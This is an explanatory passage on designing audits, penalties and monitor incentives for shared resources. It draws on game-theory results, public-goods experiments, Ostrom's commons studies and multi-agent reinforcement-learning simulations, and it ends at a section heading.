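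If five equal participants each expect 0.2 a round, the audit probability is 5 divided by the number of rounds left. In a 100-round game, it starts at about 5%, reaches 10% with 50 rounds to go and 50% with ten to go, and is 100% in the last rounds. Excluding the final round, when the planner has nothing left to threaten, the planner makes about 20 audits in 100 rounds, 31 in 1,000 and 43 in 10,000. Each tenfold increase in length adds only about 11.5 audits because the total grows with the logarithm of the number of rounds. A fixed rate of 3.1% would also use 31 audits in 1,000 rounds, but participants could then lie profitably in roughly the last 160 rounds instead of the last five.

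The planner still has to learn what each participant expects to win. Reported values are easy to manipulate, so Dai and colleagues use the share of rounds each participant wins. They assume that at least one participant always values the resource at some known minimum c or more, so every honest win is worth at least c. Their mechanism, AdaAudit, runs as follows:

1. Participants report their values, and the highest report wins. If it is below c, nobody gets the resource.
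2. If the planner has no estimate for the winner yet, it audits the winner for certain. Otherwise it audits with a probability inversely proportional to the rounds left and to the winner's estimated share of wins.
3. If the audit shows that the winner overstated its value, the planner excludes it for good and restarts everyone's estimates, since the remaining participants will now win more often.
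4. If an honest winner has no estimate, the planner calculates its share of wins so far and asks all participants whether the figure is badly wrong. If anyone says yes, the planner discards the figure and tries again after that participant's next win.

The flags work because errors in the planner's estimates hurt somebody. If the planner overestimates how often a participant should win, it audits that participant too rarely. The participant can then lie more safely and win rounds that the others should have won, so the others want to flag the error. If the estimate is too low, the participant faces too many audits and will flag the error itself. This only works if participants know how often each of them should win, as Dai and colleagues assume. Strangers who share a computing budget may know no more about this than the planner does.

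Dai and colleagues prove that AdaAudit has an equilibrium in which regret is at most n² for n participants, however long the game lasts, and the number of audits grows with the logarithm of T, the number of rounds. For five participants, the total loss is at most 25. The theorem does not cover any other equilibria that may exist.

No mechanism can avoid both regret and audits. For some distributions of needs, regret must grow at least in proportion to n. Even with two participants, regret grows at least as fast as √(T/log T) if the number of audits falls below a certain threshold. Both limits hold even if the planner knows how needs are distributed, because they arise from the liar keeping what it gained. It is not known whether a fixed number of audits could keep regret constant.

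AdaAudit's safety margins also make it audit heavily in short games. It replaces the 1 in the formula above with 4(1 + n²)/c, which is 104/c for five participants, and divides by the share of wins. If c is 0.5 and each participant wins a fifth of the time, the audit probability is 1,040 divided by the number of rounds left. The planner would audit every winner in a 1,000-round game, about a third of winners in 10,000 rounds and fewer than 1% in a million. A designer with a shorter game could start from the simpler formula and raise the rate if audits begin to find lies, but would lose the guarantee.

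Dai and colleagues also allow for a form of concealment in which each participant can shift the audit's result by up to a fixed amount. Everyone then overstates its value by that amount, so the order of the reports stays the same and the guarantees still hold. This requires the limit to be the same for everyone, because a participant that could shift the result further than the others would win rounds it should not. Random audit errors do more damage, because an honest participant can permanently lose access. For the regret to stay near √T over 10,000 rounds, at most about 1% of audits can be wrong.

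### The last rounds

Near the end of a game with a known length, exclusion stops deterring lies. With three rounds left, a participant that expects 0.2 a round would lose only 0.6 by being excluded. If the resource is worth 0.8 to it this round, it gains by lying even if an audit is certain. The damage is small because the planner excludes each liar as soon as it wins, so five participants can win at most five times in total by lying.

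In the running example, an enforcer that can exclude people copes better with a known last round than a group that relies on the threat of breakdown. Suppose everyone knows which round is last and does not discount the future. All five participants overuse in the last round, and because everyone expects this, a self-enforcing agreement would unravel back to the first round. An enforcer can prevent this because a participant still earns 6 in the last round, so anyone excluded just before it loses 6. An audit rate of 67% deters overuse in the second-to-last round, 25% in the round before it and 15% in the one before that. Overuse is therefore confined to the last round, and the enforcer needs about 12 audits in total for all five participants over 100 rounds.

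The last round needs a penalty that does not depend on future access. Each participant can leave a deposit of 4, which the enforcer returns after the final round unless an audit finds overuse. This deters overuse if the enforcer audits every participant in that round. At an audit rate of 10%, the deposit has to be 40.

Hiding the end date avoids a predictable last round but gives up the logarithmic saving in audits. If δ is 0.99, a participant that expects 0.2 a round never has more than 19.8 to lose, so the planner has to audit at least 5% of winners throughout. This requires at least 50 audits per 1,000 rounds, compared with 31 when participants do not discount and the end is known. AdaAudit's saving depends on participants valuing a distant round as much as the next one.

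### Two participants and one inspector

An enforcer may also be unable to check everyone. Solan and Zhao study one inspector who can check only one of two participants in each round. A participant gains 1 from a violation that the inspector misses and loses c, which is less than 1, from one that it catches. The inspector loses 1 from every violation, caught or not. It cannot raise the fine, so its only further threat is to inspect an offender in every later round, which removes any chance of gaining from another violation.

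A participant who ignores the future complies only if the chance of inspection is at least 1/(1 + c). If c is 0.7, that is 59%, so the inspection chances for two participants would have to add up to 118% to deter both. The inspector can do much better with patient participants, but cannot stop every violation. In the first round, at least one of the two faces an inspection chance of at most a half. If c is below 1, that participant gains on average by violating once and complying from then on.

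Solan and Zhao's best scheme therefore allows some violations as a reward for earlier compliance, but delays them as long as possible.

1. Both participants start with the same number of tokens, and the inspector chooses between them with equal probability. The participant it inspects gains tokens if it has complied, and the other loses some. In the next round, the inspector is less likely to choose the participant with more tokens.
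2. When one participant runs out of tokens, the inspector checks it with probability 1/(1 + c) in every later round, so it always complies.
3. The other participant faces the remaining probability until its next inspection. After that it repeats a cycle of several rounds in which it complies, followed by one round in which it can break the rule without being inspected.

Taking tokens from a participant that nobody inspected does not weaken deterrence, though it looks unfair. A participant deciding whether to comply compares the outcome of being inspected and found compliant with the outcome of being caught. If no inspection happens, the outcome is the same whether or not it complied. The inspector therefore saves its rewards for participants it has seen comply.

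If c is 0.7 and δ is 0.9, the incentive condition allows at most seven compliant rounds between free ones. The inspector's total discounted loss is 0.36, compared with 10 if one participant broke the rule in every round. Under an older scheme by the economist Joseph Greenberg, which moves taxpayers between three groups with different audit rates, the loss in the same case is 7.456. Solan and Zhao's scheme does better because it keeps a finer record of each participant's past and postpones rewards. Their result assumes perfect inspections, and they leave larger groups and several inspectors as open questions.

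### Auditing large groups

Sugaya and Wolitzky explain why a single shared signal stops working as a group grows. In their example, participants see only whether everybody complied. If nobody ever makes a mistake, this signal can sustain cooperation in a group of any size, because any deviation changes it. But if each participant accidentally breaks the rule in 1% of rounds, group size matters. In a group of five, the other four all comply in 96% of rounds, so one participant's choice usually decides the signal. In a group of 500, the other 499 all comply in only 0.7% of rounds, and in the remaining rounds one more deviation doesn't change the signal.

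By the channel capacity theorem, cooperation fails when the discount rate, 1 − δ, is much larger than the information that monitoring provides per participant. Random auditing comes close to this limit. When each participant faces an independent chance of an audit in each round, patient participants can sustain almost any payoffs better than the one-round equilibrium if the audit rate is much larger than (1 − δ) × log N, where N is the group size. Other monitoring methods can improve on this by at most a factor of about log N, which is roughly 6 for 500 participants and 9 for 7,000.

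In the running example, the number of audits needed is also proportional to the size of the group. The smallest audit rate with exclusion was 0.4 × (1 − δ)/δ per participant, whatever the group's size. At δ = 0.9, five participants need about one audit every four or five rounds, and 500 participants need about 22 audits per round. Each participant's share of the cost stays the same as the group grows.

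Collective punishment becomes unworkable as the group grows, even if the enforcer sees every action. The best collective scheme punishes the whole group when the number of participants who complied falls below a threshold. In a large group, chance is much more likely than any one participant's choice to push the count below that threshold. To keep chance from triggering the punishment too often, the group has to set the threshold so low that a single choice almost never matters, and then only an enormous punishment can deter cheating.

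Suppose participants err in 10% of rounds and overuse gains two-sevenths of the difference between the best and worst payoffs. By Sugaya and Wolitzky's approximate formulas, a group of 500 can deter overuse only if the discount factor δ is at least about 0.93, and a group of 1,000 needs a δ of at least about 0.991. A group of 5,000 needs 1 − δ to be at most about two billionths. In an earlier draft from 2021, Sugaya and Wolitzky concluded that a large group would do better to check a few randomly chosen contributors to a public good than to measure the total contributed.

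Sugaya and Wolitzky's example of a large group that works this way is the Federation of Quebec Maple Syrup Producers, a government-approved cartel. It has more than 7,000 members and accounts for over 90% of Canadian production. It monitors each member's sales. It can have a violator's sugar shack searched and the syrup impounded, and can pursue fines, legal action and finally the seizure of the farm. Sugaya and Wolitzky doubt that fear of a price war keeps individual producers in line. The example fits the theory but does not test it, because the federation also has legal backing.

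## Getting monitors and punishers to do their part

The syrup federation can pay inspectors and go to court. In a group without such a body, the members have to do the watching and punishing themselves, and each would rather leave it to someone else.

In the running example, one overuse gains the offender 4 and takes 2 from each of the other four participants. Suppose one of those four could prevent it by spending 3 on watching. The group would gain 1 overall, because the four would save 8, the watcher would spend 3, and the offender would lose its gain of 4. But the watcher would save only 2 for itself, so it doesn't watch. Enforcement is itself a shared good, and participants can free-ride on it as they can on the resource. Game theorists call this the second-order free-rider problem.

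### People who punish at their own expense

Fehr and Gächter (2000), in *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, tested whether people behave this way. They put 112 Zurich students in groups of four for ten rounds. Each student received 20 tokens a round to keep or put into a common project. Every token in the project paid 0.4 tokens to each of the four members, so each token contributed cost the contributor 0.6 tokens and left the group as a whole 0.6 better off. Each student earned 32 tokens a round if everyone contributed everything and 20 if nobody contributed.

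In one version, students saw what each member had contributed and could then assign one another punishment points. Each point cut the target's earnings for the round by 10%. The first point cost the punisher 1 token, and ten points cost 30. The computer shuffled the members' order on the screen each round so that nobody could build a reputation. A selfish player would never punish, and everyone could predict that, so the option should have had no effect.

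| Average contribution out of 20 | Without punishment | With punishment |
|---|---|---|
| New group each round, all rounds | 3.7 | 11.5 |
| Same group throughout, all rounds | 7.5 | 17.0 |
| Same group throughout, last round | 3.2 | 18.2 |

Students mainly punished those who contributed less than the others, and punished them more heavily the further they fell short. In fixed groups, 89% of punished low contributors gave more in the next round. In a working paper, Fehr and Gächter (1999) attribute the punishment to anger at free riders. A designer can't rely on that anger when the participants are firms or payoff-maximising programs.

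Higher contributions did not raise earnings at first, because punishment destroyed tokens of both the punisher and the punished. Fixed groups earned more with punishment only from the fourth round on, and about 20% more in the last round. Groups that changed every round earned more with punishment only in the last two rounds.

### When punishment hits the wrong people

Herrmann, Thoni and Gachter (2008), in *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*, ran nearly the same game with 1,120 students in 16 cities. One token spent on punishment now took three from the target. The effect on contributions varied enormously:

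| City | Average contribution without punishment | With punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Boston | 9.3 | 18.0 |
| Copenhagen | 11.5 | 17.7 |
| Melbourne | 4.9 | 14.1 |
| Samara | 9.7 | 11.7 |
| Muscat | 10.0 | 9.9 |
| Riyadh | 7.6 | 6.9 |
| Athens | 6.4 | 5.7 |

In five of the 16 cities Herrmann and colleagues studied, punishment made no significant difference to contributions. Students in some cities punished people who had contributed as much as they had, or more, about as hard as they punished free riders. Herrmann and colleagues call this antisocial punishment, and students contributed less in cities where there was more of it (a rank correlation of −0.90). Revenge explains part of it. Students who had been punished in one round tended to punish high contributors in the next, although this was clear in only seven cities. Antisocial punishment was also harsher where surveys found weaker rule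 of law and more tolerance of tax evasion and fare dodging. That link is suggestive at best, because the study had only one group of students per city.

In this game, even well-aimed punishment removed four tokens from the group for each token spent on it, while each extra token contributed added only 0.6. Each token spent on punishment therefore had to raise contributions by almost seven tokens for the group to break even.

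Balliet, Mulder and Van Lange later pooled 187 results in *Reward, Punishment, and Cooperation* (2011) and found that punishment raised cooperation by 0.70 standard deviations and rewards by 0.51, a difference that was not statistically significant. They also point out that a measure can raise cooperation and still be inefficient. In *Institutions and Cooperation*, Jin, Spadaro and Balliet covered a far larger set of experiments, with about 230,000 participants, and found that sanctions and communication raised cooperation most among the features they compared.

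*Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games* (Alsobay, Rand and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence on how punishment affects total payoff. The researchers varied 14 features of the game at once, including group size, length and the price of punishment, and ran 360 conditions with 7,100 people. Their efficiency score is 0 when nobody contributes and 1 when everybody contributes everything. Punishment raised contributions from 73% to 80% of what people had, but lowered efficiency from 0.71 to 0.63. In a second wave, with several groups in each condition, the average loss was smaller and only marginally significant. The effect varied widely between settings, with punishment cutting efficiency from 0.72 to 0.40 in one and raising it from 0.63 to 0.81 in another.

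Whether members could chat was more than three times as important as any other feature for predicting the result. Longer games made punishment work better only if members could talk. The damage a punisher could do per coin hardly mattered, although Alsobay and colleagues acknowledge that their model may have missed an effect. They also asked 553 people, 53 of them academics, to forecast the second wave, and none did better than the statistical model. A designer who wants participants to punish one another should therefore let them talk and run a trial that measures total payoff as well as compliance.

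### Monitors who answer to the users

Outside the laboratory, some groups have policed shared resources for centuries. In her 1990 book *Governing the Commons*, Elinor Ostrom compared long-lasting arrangements for managing forests, pastures, irrigation systems and fisheries, and drew eight design principles from them. Two of the principles are that monitors are users or answer to the users, and that penalties start small and rise with the seriousness and repetition of the offence.

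One of her cases, which the political scientist Margaret McKean had documented, was a set of Japanese villages that shared mountain forests and meadows. The villages decided when the commons opened each season and what households could cut. They appointed "detectives" to patrol, and in one village young men patrolled on horseback in pairs. The detectives could demand cash and sake from anyone they caught and keep both. The village confiscated the illegal harvest, and the offender had to pay a fine to recover their tools and horse. In the worst cases the village could ostracise or banish a household, but it rarely did.

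A detective once found members of leading households cutting poles before the official opening day. Their vegetables needed the poles for support at once, and they thought the village head had set the date too late. Their only penalty was a donation to the village school. A fixed penalty would have treated them as ordinary thieves, even though the date was badly chosen.

The sake rewarded the detectives for work that benefited everybody. Other groups made monitoring almost effortless. Where farmers take turns drawing water from a canal, the next farmer in line is already there and has good reason to object if the current one takes longer than their turn.

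By the earlier arithmetic, a light first penalty would not deter overuse on its own. Ostrom argues that most users comply as long as they believe others do. A small fine shows them that monitors catch offenders, and it doesn't drive away someone who made a mistake or had a bad year. The threat of heavier penalties still has to deter the rest.

In 2010 Michael Cox, Gwen Arnold and Sergio Villamayor Tomás reviewed 91 later studies of her principles and found them well supported. Most were case studies, and nobody had assigned monitors to villages at random. Groups that get along well may find it easier both to appoint monitors and to protect their forest, so the evidence for each principle is weaker than the evidence for the principles as a whole.

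### When the accused hits back

Punishers often have to keep living beside the people they punish, who may retaliate. In 2008, the economist Nikos Nikiforakis added a stage to the contribution game in which players could punish those who had punished them. About a quarter of punishments drew retaliation. Cooperators became less willing to punish, cooperation broke down, and groups earned less than groups without punishment.

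Hiding the punisher's name does not fully prevent retaliation. Students in the 16-city study never learned who had punished them, but many took revenge on high contributors, the most likely punishers. It is safer to have an enforcer impose the penalty, or to require several participants to vote for it. Moving punishment to a central body need not weaken it, since Balliet and colleagues found no difference in effect between central and peer-run incentives. The enforcer can also penalize retaliation as a deviation, but the group must then be able to tell it from legitimate punishment, so participants have to state publicly what they are punishing.

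### Agreeing to call off the punishment

A threat can also fail because everyone would gain by not carrying it out. Suppose two participants each earn 10 if both keep to their quotas and 6 if both overuse. If only one overuses, it earns 14 and the other earns 2. Under the breakdown rule, both overuse after an offence and earn 6 a round. Either could then propose returning to the quotas, and both would gain by agreeing, but a participant who expects to be let off will overuse again.

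Joseph Farrell and Eric Maskin analysed this problem in 1989. They call an equilibrium weakly renegotiation-proof if no future it prescribes is better for everyone than another future it prescribes. The breakdown rule fails this test because both participants get more after good behaviour (10 each) than after an offence (6 each).

Their remedy is a punishment that the injured party benefits from. After an offence, the offender keeps to its quota for one round while the other overuses, and then both return to their quotas. The offender earns 2 in that round and the victim 14, so the victim has no reason to call off the punishment. The offender will go through with it if δ is at least 0.5. Refusing would earn it 6 instead of 2, a gain of 4, but it would face the same punishment a round later and lose 8. The first offence brings the same gain and loss, so it is not worthwhile either. This punishment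 requires no more patience from the players than permanent breakdown did.

The same approach doesn't work with the five participants of the running example. If four overuse while the offender keeps to its quota, each of the four earns only 8 and would prefer to go back to earning 10. Suspending the offender and dividing its quota among the others gives each of them 12. A fine paid to the others has a similar effect. Both penalties benefit the people who must carry them out, but they also give those people a motive to accuse the innocent, so the evidence has to come from a source that doesn't gain from the punishment.

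Forbidding participants to talk might preserve a threat that hurts everyone, such as Green and Porter's price wars. But in Alsobay and colleagues' experiment, communication did more than any other feature to make punishment worthwhile.

### Idle and bribed monitors

Paying a specialist to watch shifts the second-order problem from everyone else to the specialist. A monitor paid only for catching cheats earns nothing when the scheme works, and one on a flat wage gets paid even without watching. To address this, the economist David Rahman proposed in 2012 having participants occasionally break the rule on purpose, in secret, and paying the monitor for noticing.

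Suppose watching costs the monitor 0.5 a round. If the enforcer arranges for someone to overuse the resource in 5% of rounds and pays the monitor 10 for each of these offences it reports, the payments exactly cover the cost of watching, so the enforcer should pay slightly more than 10. The monitor could also collect the payments by accusing somebody in every round without looking. The enforcer can make this unprofitable by auditing every accusation and charging the monitor a little over 0.5 for each false one. The planted offences cost the group about 0.2 a round.

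Bribery calls for different arithmetic. Suppose an offender faces a fine of 20 and the monitor earns 5 for reporting it. A later check uncovers 10% of concealed offences, and the offender then pays the fine after all. Silence is therefore worth up to 18 to the offender. The monitor gives up 5 by keeping quiet and risks losing some amount F if exposed, so no bribe can satisfy both sides when

5 + 0.1F ≥ 18,

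which requires F to be at least 130. A monitor with a well-paid job or a large deposit has that much to lose, but a casual volunteer does not. Raising the reward for reporting to 15 lowers the requirement to 30. Gary Becker and George Stigler suggested in 1974 that enforcers could simply receive the fine, which leaves no room for a bribe. It also makes an innocent participant worth 20 to a dishonest monitor, so the reward should depend on evidence that the monitor cannot fabricate.

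### Paying monitors when nobody learns the truth

Both remedies work only if someone at least occasionally finds out what happened. If nobody ever does, the enforcer can still compare two monitors' reports, a method called peer prediction after work by Nolan Miller, Paul Resnick and Richard Zeckhauser in 2005.

Suppose a participant overuses in 10% of rounds. Two monitors watch it separately, and each gets the right impression 80% of the time. A monitor who thinks it saw overuse should still expect the other to have seen compliance, with a probability of 62%, because overuse is rare. If the enforcer paid the same for any matching reports, this monitor would do better to say that all was well. Agreement on the rarer report has to pay more:

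| Reports | Payment to each monitor |
|---|---|
| Both say overuse | 15 |
| Both say compliance | 5 |
| They differ | 0 |

A monitor who has seen signs of overuse now expects 5.8 for reporting them and 3.1 for denying them. One who has seen compliance expects 3.9 for reporting it and 3.2 for claiming overuse. Before looking, an honest monitor expects 4.4 a round. One who never looks expects 3.9 by always claiming overuse or 3.7 by always reporting compliance, so watching adds 0.5 a round over the better of these. The enforcer can recover most of the payment by charging each monitor a fixed fee of 3.9 to take part.

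All of this assumes that the other monitor is honest. If the two agree to always report overuse, each earns 15 a round without checking. If they agree to always report compliance, each earns 5. Both agreements are also equilibria, and both pay the monitors more than honest reporting does.

In 2013, Anirban Dasgupta and Arpita Ghosh proposed a payment rule that doesn't reward monitors for always giving the same report. The enforcer pays two monitors when their reports on the same participant match, and deducts the same amount when one monitor's report on that participant matches the other's report on a different participant. Monitors who always give the same report match in both comparisons, so they earn nothing. Honest monitors match 68% of the time on the same participant and 62% of the time across different ones, so they earn a small profit on average, which the enforcer can increase by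 raising the payment and the deduction together.

The correction does not stop monitors who agree to accuse one particular participant and clear another. Their reports match perfectly on each participant and differ from one participant to the other, as honest reports could. Choosing the pairs at random and keeping each monitor's partner secret makes such a deal harder to arrange. Occasional audits are better still, because they can catch false reports even when the monitors agree.

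### Participants who cheat together

The calculations in earlier sections mostly tested whether one participant would gain by cheating alone. Li and Hao (2018), in *Cooperation Enforcement and Collusion Resistance in Repeated Public Goods Games*, ask when a single player can keep a whole group contributing, even if some members collude. Every round, each of n players contributes one token or nothing, and the game multiplies the pot by r and divides it equally. Everyone sees every choice. One player follows a fixed rule, such as contributing only if all the others contributed in the previous round.

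Such a rule can hold every opponent to the payoff of full cooperation only if r is greater than n/2. A player who withholds a token gains 1 − r/n. The rule-follower can retaliate only by withholding its own token, which reduces the offender's payoff by r/n. This loss exceeds the gain only when r/n is above one half. The running example does not meet this condition, since a cheat gains 4 and one retaliating participant can take away only 2. At least three of the other four must retaliate to make overuse unprofitable.

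Li and Hao then prove that no colluding group of m players can raise its average payoff if such a rule exists. If k of them contribute and everyone outside the group does too, each colluder's average payoff changes by

(m − k)(n − mr)/(mn).

A group of m colluders gains by withholding tokens only if r is below n/m, which cannot happen for two or more colluders when r exceeds n/2. It is fair to assume that outsiders keep contributing, because that is the best case for the colluders. The result depends less on the rule than it seems to, because with r above n/2, any two players together get back more than one token for each token they put in. A pair that shares its earnings therefore has no reason to cheat even without the rule. The theorem does not cover games with r below n/2, where a pair would be tempted to collude.

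Simulations with three players and r = 2 showed a different weakness. One learning program facing two rule-followers soon learned to contribute. Two programs that learned separately against one rule-follower did not, and cooperation collapsed. When the two learned as an alliance against a rule announced in advance, cooperation returned, so here it was easier to get cooperation from a coordinated pair than from two players adapting to each other.

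In the running example, two participants who overuse together gain 2 each, a group of three gains nothing, and a group of four loses, because colluders also damage one another. Individual fines easily deter the pair as long as the evidence is sound. With the usual alarm and a fine of 7.3, overusing together raises the pair's expected fines by about 8, for a joint gain of 4. Even if the fines go to the other participants, so that each colluder gets back a quarter of its partner's fine, the extra cost is still about 6.

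Colluders are more dangerous when they can corrupt the evidence. If they vouch for each other and halve the detection rate to 0.3, their extra loss falls to about 2.7 and cheating becomes profitable. The enforcer can draw its witnesses at random or turn the partners against each other, as competition authorities do when they spare the first cartel member to confess. Each colluder nets about 0.6 a round, worth about 6.3 at δ = 0.9 if it expects the arrangement to last, so a reward of 7.3 and immunity for the first to report would be enough to break up the pair. The convicted partner's fine should be well above the reward, say 15, or the two could stage a confession every round and keep their joint gain of 4.

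## Tuning penalties in simulations with learning agents

The formulas so far need numbers that a designer may not have. The fine of 7.3 follows from a gain of 4, a detection rate of 60% and a false-alarm rate of 5%, but few designers know how much participants gain from overuse in every situation. A designer who can simulate the resource can instead find the penalty by experiment. The simulated participants use reinforcement learning, trying actions and coming to repeat those that bring high rewards. The designer lets them learn under one penalty, checks whether they cheat, and adjusts the penalty.

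### Harvest, a simulated commons

*A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* (Perolat, Beattie and colleagues, 2017) introduced Harvest, the best-known test environment. Twelve agents walk around a grid and collect apples worth 1 each. At each step, a picked apple has a 10% chance of growing back if more than four others remain within two squares, 5% if three or four remain, 1% if one or two remain, and 0% if none do. A stripped patch therefore stays bare until the game restarts after 1,000 steps. Agents can also fire a beam that removes another agent from play for 25 steps.

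A single agent on a small map learned to harvest sustainably. In groups, agents at first wandered at random, and apples stayed plentiful. After about 900 games they collected so fast that they emptied the map halfway through, and at the low point they gathered less than half as many apples as when they acted at random. From about the 1,500th game the harvest recovered and slightly passed its early level. The agents had learned to shoot one another rather than to harvest with restraint, and with fewer agents in play the apples had time to regrow. When Perolat and colleagues gave the shooting beam to only one of the twelve agents, that agent drove the others out of a territory and harvested sustainably inside it.

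The total harvest recovered while the number of agents still in play fell. A designer who tracked only the harvest would have mistaken the recovery for cooperation, so Perolat and colleagues also measured the number of agents in play, equality, and the average time at which agents collected apples.

Versions of Harvest now differ in their penalties, so a result from one may not hold in another. In the version in *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* (2026), for example, the beam subtracts 1 from its user's reward and 50 from the target's.

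### Trying a range of fines

The simplest way to tune a fine is to train new agents under each candidate value. Tang, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Punishment for Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games*, did this in a game where five agents each contribute 1 or nothing to a pot, which is tripled and divided equally among them. An agent gains 0.4 by withholding its contribution, so if all four others fine it, each fine has to exceed 0.1 to make withholding unprofitable.

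The learning agents needed larger fines than the formula's minimum. With fines of 0.2, they all cooperated only if imposing a full fine cost the punisher no more than 0.4. With fines of 0.3, they cooperated at every cost tested, up to 1.4. Learners see noisy rewards, so a penalty that barely outweighs the gain from cheating is a weak signal, and the minimum from a formula is best treated as a starting point.

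Tang and colleagues' agents also learn which actions deserve a fine. Each agent trains a network to predict which of another agent's possible actions would hurt it most, and fines actions in proportion to the network's score. An agent that contributed a tenth of its share received 79% of the full fine, and one that contributed a fifth received 70%. When the researchers replaced the trained network with a random one, the group's reward fell by at least 70% in all four of their more complex games. The agents also punish less often when punishment has stopped reducing cheating. Punishing less often made almost no difference among learning agents, which soon complied, but it saved money against opponents that never changed their behavior.

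### A planner that anticipates learning

Trying every value takes a lot of computation when a scheme has many settings. The alternative is to nest two loops. In the inner loop, the participants learn under the current penalties. In the outer loop, a planner changes the penalties according to how they affect that learning. *Adaptive Mechanism Design* (Baumann, Graepel and Shawe-Taylor, 2018) presents a planner that looks one learning step ahead.

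Let θᵢ be the number that sets how often participant i complies, Uᵢ its payoff after fines, and W the total payoff before fines. The planner changes the fine P by

ΔP = a × Σᵢ b × (∂²Uᵢ/∂P∂θᵢ) × (∂W/∂θᵢ),

where a and b are the sizes of the planner's and the participants' learning steps. The first derivative measures how much a higher fine pushes participant i towards compliance. The second measures how much the group gains when i moves that way.

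In the two-participant version of the running example, each earns 10 if both comply and 6 if both overuse, while a lone overuser earns 14 and the other earns 2. Suppose the enforcer sees every overuse and each participant starts by complying 25% of the time. In Baumann and colleagues' setup, the chance of complying is x = e^θ/(1 + e^θ), which changes with θ at the rate x(1 − x), so the first derivative is 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.1875. Complying adds 4 to the total payoff, so the second is 4 × 0.1875 = 0.75. Their product is 0.14 for each participant, and the fine rises by 0.28 × a × b in the first step.

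Until the fine reaches 4, however, the participants are still learning to overuse. As their compliance approaches zero, so does x(1 − x), and the planner almost stops learning. The outcome depends on which side learns faster. If the participants take small steps, the fine passes 4 only if a is greater than 1 divided by the initial compliance rate, so here a must exceed 4.

| Planner's step size a | Lowest compliance | Final fine | Final compliance |
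|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | near 0% | 1.2 | near 0% |
| 5 | 5% | 12.7 | near 100% |
| 10 | 15% | 15.7 | near 100% |

In the last two rows, the fine overshoots because nothing in the formula makes the planner stop at 4. Baumann and colleagues capped the planner's payments and subtracted a small charge for using them.

The researchers tested the planner on a dilemma that pays each player 3 for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection. If only one player defects, the defector gets 4 and the other gets 0. After 4,000 games without the planner, the players almost never cooperated. With it, both cooperated in 98.7% of games. The planner first rewarded cooperation, then switched to punishing defection once defection was rare, because a rare act requires few punishments. When the researchers turned the planner off for another 4,000 games, mutual cooperation fell to 0.5%. Cooperation survived the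 planner's removal only in a different game, where cooperating is already the best response to a partner who cooperates. A designer who plans to withdraw a penalty should therefore check whether compliance is an equilibrium without it.

Those results assume that the planner knows the payoffs exactly. When it had to estimate them from play, which is closer to a real designer's position, mutual cooperation reached only 61% and the planner spent more than four times as much on incentives.

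Recent planners work on larger problems. In *Exploring cooperation mechanisms via deep reinforcement learning in network common-pool resource games* (2026), a planner learns to share resources among overlapping local pools, and the researchers translate its policy into readable rules based on the state of the resource and each participant's number of connections. In 2025, Koster and colleagues trained a planner on records of human play and on programs that imitate people, so the simulated participants are more like real ones.

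The timing of fines also matters when the resource can run down. *Proactive Incentive Regulation in Multi-Agent Systems with Environmental Feedback* (2026) analyses a model in which fines imposed while the resource is abundant can lead to full cooperation, but fines imposed once it is scarce rarely do and can cause cycles instead.

### Participants that set each other's incentives

A group without a planner can let its members learn to influence one another. Yang, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents*, gave each agent a second network that decides how much reward to pay the others for what they do. Training repeats four steps:

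1. The agents play with their current behaviour and payments.
2. Each adjusts its behaviour to earn more, counting the payments it received.
3. The agents play again.
4. Each adjusts its payments to raise its own earnings in the second game, minus the cost of what it paid in the first.

An ordinary "pay" action works badly because the recipient changes its behaviour only after many rounds of learning, long after the payer has spent the money. The four steps connect the payment with its later effect.

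Yang and colleagues tested this in Cleanup, a game in which apples grow only if somebody cleans a river and cleaning earns nothing. One of two agents became the cleaner, and the other collected almost all the apples and rewarded the cleaner. Together they earned nearly as much as agents under one central controller.

Agents make these payments for their own benefit, though. In a prisoner's dilemma against an ordinary learner that could not pay, the paying agent bribed its opponent to cooperate and then defected. The pair's combined payoff was about −3, compared with −2 when both cooperated.

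Incentives learned this way also depend on the scale of the payoffs. If the price of fish doubles, the gain from overuse rises from 4 to 8, and a fine of 5 stops working although the dilemma is the same. In *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* (Altmann, Phan and colleagues, 2026), agents compare rewards and transfer the difference instead of a fixed amount. In the two-participant example, a lone overuser would end up with 2 and its victim with 14, so complying is the better choice whatever the other does. Doubling every payoff also doubles the transfer.

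Altmann and colleagues varied the rewards during training, making them grow steadily, decay, jump suddenly or oscillate. Their method maintained its level of cooperation in a 12-agent Harvest and three smaller games, apart from brief dips when oscillating rewards came close to zero. Yang and colleagues' method did so only in a four-agent coin-collecting game. A method with fixed payments had done slightly better than the new method in Harvest while rewards stayed constant, but it withstood only steady growth there and failed every other test. The new method relies on agents' statements about their own rewards, so a false statement can cause an innocent agent to be penalised. Altmann and colleagues leave random audits of these statements to future work.

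### Contracts with penalty clauses

Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell (2022), in *Get It in Writing*, let agents agree on penalties before play starts. One agent proposes a contract, a rule for transferring reward between agents depending on what they do, and any other agent can veto it. If all accept, the transfers happen automatically. An agent can still choose any action, but it cannot avoid the transfer the contract sets for that action.

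Their example is a prisoner's dilemma in which both players get −1 if they cooperate and −2 if they defect, while a lone defector gets 0 and its victim −3. The contract makes any defector pay the other player 1.5, so a lone defector and its victim each get −1.5. Cooperating is now better whether the other player cooperates (−1 instead of −1.5) or defects (−1.5 instead of −2). Both players sign because they expect −1 with the contract and −2 without it. In the running two-participant example, any transfer above 4 has the same effect.

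Christoffersen and colleagues proved that if agents see everything and can write sufficiently detailed contracts, every subgame-perfect equilibrium gives the group the highest possible total payoff. Much simpler contracts are enough if the state of the game always shows who deviated, which is another form of the attribution requirement. The proposer can keep the whole gain, because the others will accept any contract that leaves them no worse off. The guarantee fails if several agents can propose contracts.

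In Harvest, their contract charges an agent for taking an apple that has fewer than four others within a radius of five, and divides the charge equally among the other agents. The agents choose the charge, from 0 to 10 apples' worth. Learning to bargain and play at the same time worked poorly in the more complex games, so the researchers first had the agents practise under randomly drawn contracts, then froze their play and trained them to propose and accept contracts.

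With two, four and eight agents, this nearly always matched or beat a central controller in the more complex games. The exception was Harvest with two agents, who had so much space that they hardly affected each other and did best with no contract. The researchers wrote the form of each contract by hand, and the program detected violations without error. In *CoopEval* (2026), language-model agents each propose a contract, and then the group votes.

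### Sanctions that agents learn from one another

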